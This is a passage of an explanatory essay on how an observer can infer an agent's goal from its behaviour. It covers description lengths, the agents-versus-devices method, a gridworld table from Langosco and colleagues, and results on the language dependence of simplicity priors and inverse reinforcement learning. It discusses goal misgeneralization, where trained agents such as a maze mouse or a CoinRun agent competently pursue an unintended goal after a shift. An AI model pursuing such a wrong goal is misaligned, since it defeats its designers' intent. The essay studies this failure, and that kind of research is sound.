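The two readings fit the training levels about equally well, since collecting three keys before opening any chests barely hurts performance. They are also about the same length, at 28 bits for "all the keys, then all the chests" and 32 for "as many keys as possible, sometimes visiting chests". Length therefore gives little reason to prefer either, and telling them apart requires testing the behaviour.

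A suitable test would place a chest one square off the route to the next key while the agent is holding a key. An agent that collects all the keys first should walk past the chest, and one that collects keys and chests together should usually make the detour. After the last key, the keys-first agent should go straight to the chests, while an agent that only sometimes visits chests might leave some unopened.

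Barnett's idea of hand-programmed agents would work well here with a few additions. Besides his key-collector and chest-opener, researchers could program one agent that takes all the keys and then all the chests, and another that goes to whichever useful object is nearest. They could run the trained agent in mazes where these four would move differently and count how many of its moves each programmed agent predicts. To keep the inventory display from confusing the result, they could draw the keys the agent holds as plain dots in both training and testing.

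## A gridworld in which description lengths were computed

Most of the description lengths so far come from a made-up vocabulary. Langosco and colleagues also calculated some lengths from probabilities in a gridworld, a maze of squares small enough that they could score every candidate goal. They wanted to check their definition of goal misgeneralization, which needs a formal way to tell an agent that pursues a goal from one that merely moves. They took their method from *Agents and Devices* by Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), which compares two ways of explaining the same behaviour.

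### Agents and devices

The first way treats the system as an agent, meaning a goal plus a planner that pursues it. The second treats it as a device, meaning a policy with no separate goal. These are two kinds of explanation, and one system can have both. Orseau and colleagues mention a thermostat, which we can describe about equally briefly as a rule for switching on the heating or as a goal of keeping a room near a set temperature. For a network that plays the board game Go, the agent description is much shorter. Describing the network as a device takes a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, but describing its goal as winning takes a few words, even if the network only reacts to the current position.

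Write τ for a path, R for a goal and d for a bare policy. Each explanation averages over all its candidates, and this average is called a mixture:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) × η(d)

Here η is the weight a candidate has before anyone sees the path. If agent and device start with equal odds, the probability that the path is an agent's is

p_agent(τ) / (p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ))

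and the updated weight of each goal, its posterior, is

η(R | τ) = p(τ | R) × η(R) / p_agent(τ)

An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits to describe an outcome with probability p, so the mixture that gives a path the higher probability also gives it the shorter description.

The planner in the agent mixture is given the maze layout. It makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The error rate ε is unknown, so the calculation averages the path's probability over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If a path has T moves and each is the only best move, its average probability is 1/(T + 1).

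Suppose the maze has 300 open squares and a path makes 20 such moves. Naming the target square takes log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits, and allowing for the unknown error rate takes log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits. The total is 12.6 bits, compared with 40 bits for spelling out the 20 moves at 2 bits each.

The device in Langosco and colleagues' version detects only whether the square in front of it is empty, a wall, the start or the goal. All policies limited to this information have equal weight. A device does well when the same move is always right for a given view, so it does badly in a maze, where an agent facing an empty square sometimes has to go on and sometimes has to turn.

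### Four kinds of path

Langosco and colleagues didn't train a network for this experiment. They wrote rules that generate paths on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, in imitation of what trained agents might do:

- **In distribution.** The goal is on its usual square, and the path takes the shortest route there.
- **Goal misgeneralization.** The goal has moved to a random square, but the path still takes the shortest route to the usual one. The researchers modelled this on the mouse that goes to the corner.
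- **Capability failure.** The goal is on its usual square, but the start has moved. The path wanders at random for 50 moves, unless it happens to cross the one route that the policy has memorised, which it then follows to the goal.
- **Robust.** The goal has moved, and the path takes the shortest route to its new square.

They report the negative logarithm of each mixture's probability, so lower numbers mean shorter descriptions. The last column converts the difference to bits, taking the logarithms to be natural ones, as in Orseau and colleagues' paper:

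| Path | Agent | Device | Bits saved by the agent account |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 22 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 23 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | −4 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 29 |

For the misgeneralizing path, a saving of 23 bits gives odds of about 8 million to 1 that an agent produced it. For the capability failure, Langosco and colleagues put the probability of an agent at 0.0674.

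The capability failure is easy to check by hand. Describing a random choice among four moves takes ln 4, or 1.39, nats, so describing 50 of them takes 69.3. Both accounts are close to this length, so neither captures much of a pattern in the path. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result for 100 random moves, with 141.6 nats for the device and 144.1 for the agent.

The description lengths therefore distinguish a path that heads competently for the wrong square from one that heads nowhere, as Langosco and colleagues wanted. When Orseau and colleagues scored a path that followed the walls, the description length was 20 for the device account and 46 for the agent account, so the method favored the device account even though an observer might have said that the system wanted to avoid the walls.

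The CoinRun agent that keeps moving right could be a harder case. Suppose a path runs 15 squares to the right along an open row and stops at the end. Orseau and colleagues' formula gives a device that makes the same move k times in the same situation a probability of 6 / ((k + 1)(k + 2)(k + 3)), which is 1 in 816 for k = 15. Naming one of 300 squares and going straight there has a probability of about 1 in 4,800. The device account is about six times as probable, so by this test the run looks more like a reflex than the pursuit of a particular square.

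Nobody has published such a calculation for CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues say that the mixtures quickly become intractable in large environments and that a useful prior over goals is hard to define. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also notes that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small gridworlds.

### Why the table doesn't rank the goals

The description length is 10.5 for the robust path and 14.1 for the misgeneralizing path. These figures are for different paths, so the gap between them doesn't show that the intended goal is simpler. A longer path, or one with more equally good routes to choose from, has a greater description length whatever its goal is. For example, the in-distribution path heads for the same square as the misgeneralizing one, but its description length is only 5.7.

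The goals all have the same description length, because every accessible square and "wherever the goal is" have equal prior weight. In a maze of 300 squares, that is about 8.2 bits each. On any single path, "wherever the goal is" refers to a square that is also a possible goal in its own right. To tell a robust agent from one that pursues that particular square, an observer has to score several paths together, with the goal in different places.

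The planner adds no bits to the agent account. Orseau and colleagues recognized that this could make too many things look like agents. For one version of their method, which penalizes devices for computing time, they suggest compensating by counting each goal's description length twice. Leaving out the planner's length also affects the table. If the agent account had to include 80 bits for a search procedure, as in the warehouse, the device account of the misgeneralizing path would be shorter by 57 bits. The agent account would then need several paths to make up for the length of its planner.

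The table can't test whether an agent pursues the goal with the shorter description, because all the candidate goals have equally long descriptions and the researchers, rather than a training algorithm, chose which square each path would go to.

### One path after the shift

A smaller example illustrates the posterior over goals. A mouse stands in the middle of a straight corridor, with square A five squares to its left and square B five squares to its right. The two candidate goals, "go to A" and "go to the cheese", have equal prior weight.

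In training, the cheese is always on A, so the best move is the same under both goals. Every training path, including any with mistakes, therefore has the same probability under each goal. The odds between the two goals start even and are still even after a thousand paths.

Now the cheese moves to B, and the mouse walks five squares left. It has the usual four moves, although up and down only bump it into a wall. If it makes k wrong moves out of T, and each square has one best move, Orseau and colleagues' formula gives the path a probability of

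(1/3)^k / ((T + 1) × C(T, k))

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose which k moves are wrong. Under "go to A" no move is wrong, and the probability is 1/6. Under "go to the cheese" all five are wrong, and it is 1/6 × 1/243. A single path has moved the odds from even to 243 to 1 in favour of A.

Something similar happens in one of Orseau and colleagues' own runs, where the possible goals are four balloons in a maze. The path turns away from one balloon early on, but the other three remain possible for more than a dozen moves. The green balloon becomes clearly the most likely goal only after the path passes the entrance to a corridor.

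If a simplicity prior gave "go to the cheese" a 3-bit lead in the corridor example, the odds would be 8 to 1 in its favour throughout training and about 30 to 1 against it after the test path. The prior would determine the forecast by itself only before the shift, when nothing else distinguishes the goals.

### Two small languages

Relying on the prior at that point is a problem because the prior depends on the language. Here are two codes for goals in the corridor. In both, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where one ends.

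| Goal | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 0 | 110 |
| Go to A | 10 | 0 |
| Go back to the start | 110 | 10 |
| Go to B | 111 | 111 |

In the first language, "go to the cheese" takes 1 bit and "go to A" takes 2, so the odds favour the cheese by 2 to 1. In the second, the cheese goal takes 3 bits and the A goal takes 1, so the odds favour A by 4 to 1. One person might prefer the first language because it suits a world of objects, while another might prefer the second because it suits a world of places. Once the mouse has walked to A, the odds favour A by about 120 to 1 in the first language and 970 to 1 in the second, so the choice of language hardly matters.

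If switching languages changes each description's length by at most c bits, two goals are guaranteed to keep their order only when their lengths differ by more than 2c, because the switch could lengthen the shorter description by c and shorten the longer one by c. In the table, c is 2 and no two goals differ by more than 4 bits, so none of the rankings is guaranteed. If c were 100 bits for two real programming languages, only gaps of more than 200 bits would guarantee the order.

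The differences in length between short English goal descriptions have been far smaller, at 8 bits for the cheese and the corner and 12 bits for keys and chests. When one rule contains the other, the ranking depends less on the choice of language, because most languages build long phrases out of short ones.

### What Armstrong and Mindermann proved

All these calculations assume the planner is known. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer can conclude when both the planner and the goal are unknown. Their observer already knows the agent's policy in every situation, so more observation can't help. A planner and a goal are compatible with the policy if the planner outputs that policy when given that goal.

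Their first theorem is that for any policy and any goal, some planner makes the two compatible. The planner from the warehouse example, which ignores its goal, is enough to prove this. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal.

The main result adds a simplicity prior. It concerns languages in which a few basic operations are short to write, such as applying a planner to a goal or reversing the sign of both. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if turning a compatible pair into one of the empty pairs, or into its sign-reversed twin, never adds more than c bits to its shortest description. (The empty pairs are the ones from the warehouse, where either the planner or the goal contains the whole policy.) For any such language they prove that

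- every empty pair is within c bits of the shortest pair compatible with the policy
- reversing the sign of both planner and goal gives another compatible pair, whose length is within c bits of the original's.

The proof is short because the definition of a reasonable language already includes most of what the proof needs. The substantive claim is that ordinary languages meet the definition with a small c. This seems right, since each operation takes only a line or two of code.

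Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove that the right pair is longer than the empty ones. They conjecture that it is in the case of people, because human biases take a lot of detail to describe and judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person.

One objection is that the shortest way to write a mouse's policy may be "search for a route to the corner". An empty pair would have to contain this phrase and add something to it, so the sensible pair would be the shortest. If c is 10, the theorem allows odds of up to 1,000 to 1 in favour of the sensible pair over an empty one. The objection may well be right for a simple agent, but the sensible pair would be shorter by only a few bits, and a change of language can reverse a difference of that size.

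Penalizing computing time as well as length doesn't fix the simplicity prior. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the planner that ignores its goal runs about as fast as the policy it contains, so its combined penalty is still among the lowest.

The sign-reversed pair also appears in the corridor, because averaging over every error rate from 0 to 1 includes mice that almost always make the wrong move. If the mouse could only go left or right, walking five squares left would have a probability of 1/6 under both "go to A" and "go to the cheese", since a mouse with an error rate near 1 would walk away from the cheese almost every time. The two goals would therefore still have equal odds after the shift. With four moves, "go to A" is favored, but only because there are three wrong moves and one right one.

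If we assumed the error rate was at most one half, the odds would be 63 to 1 in favour of A, even with two moves. That assumption is reasonable for mice, but we could not justify it by observing this mouse, however long we watched.

### What it costs to fix the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about likely goals or about what counts as roughly rational. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried two sets of assumptions. Both include the assumption that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. One adds that the demonstrator is close to optimal, and the other adds that the observer knows the demonstrator's goal in some of the tasks.

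A neural network learned the planners of simulated people on a grid, some of whom were short-sighted or overconfident. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the network only approximated a planner, and its inaccuracy far outweighed the benefit, so an exact planner with slightly wrong assumptions did better.

Knowing some of the goals is also harder with trained agents than with people, because designers know which reward they gave but not whether the agent pursues it. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoid modelling the planner by training a network on examples of behaviour paired with the true reward. The network then infers rewards from new behaviour, even when that behaviour is far from optimal. Their guarantee requires the new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the examples, so it may not hold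 after a shift.

The simplest option is to fix one planner in advance, as the gridworld calculation does. This removes the empty pairs but still doesn't determine the goal. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, can identify a reward only up to a "potential". In a maze, this could be a bonus that the mouse gains on entering a square and loses on leaving it, which doesn't change the best route.

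*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version in which the reward is also undetermined in situations that never occur. Two goals tie in training because of this second kind of indeterminacy, so even perfect knowledge of the planner would not rule out either goal.

A fixed planner may also be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very mild errors in the assumed planner can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. In CoinRun, for example, an observer who wrongly assumed that the agent remembers what it has passed would count every coin the agent left behind as evidence that it doesn't want coins.

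Assuming that the agent plans perfectly isn't enough either, unless the observer also fixes the agent's beliefs. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) show in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that if both the goal and the beliefs can vary, every system acts optimally for some combination of the two, though the combination may be trivial. For example, a mouse that walks away from the cheese could be planning perfectly to reach the cheese but have a false belief about its location.

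The assumed planner is correct in the gridworld because Langosco and colleagues used a shortest-path rule to generate every path except the capability failure. With a trained network, an observer would have to find out how the network chooses its moves before trusting the goal that such a calculation assigns to it.
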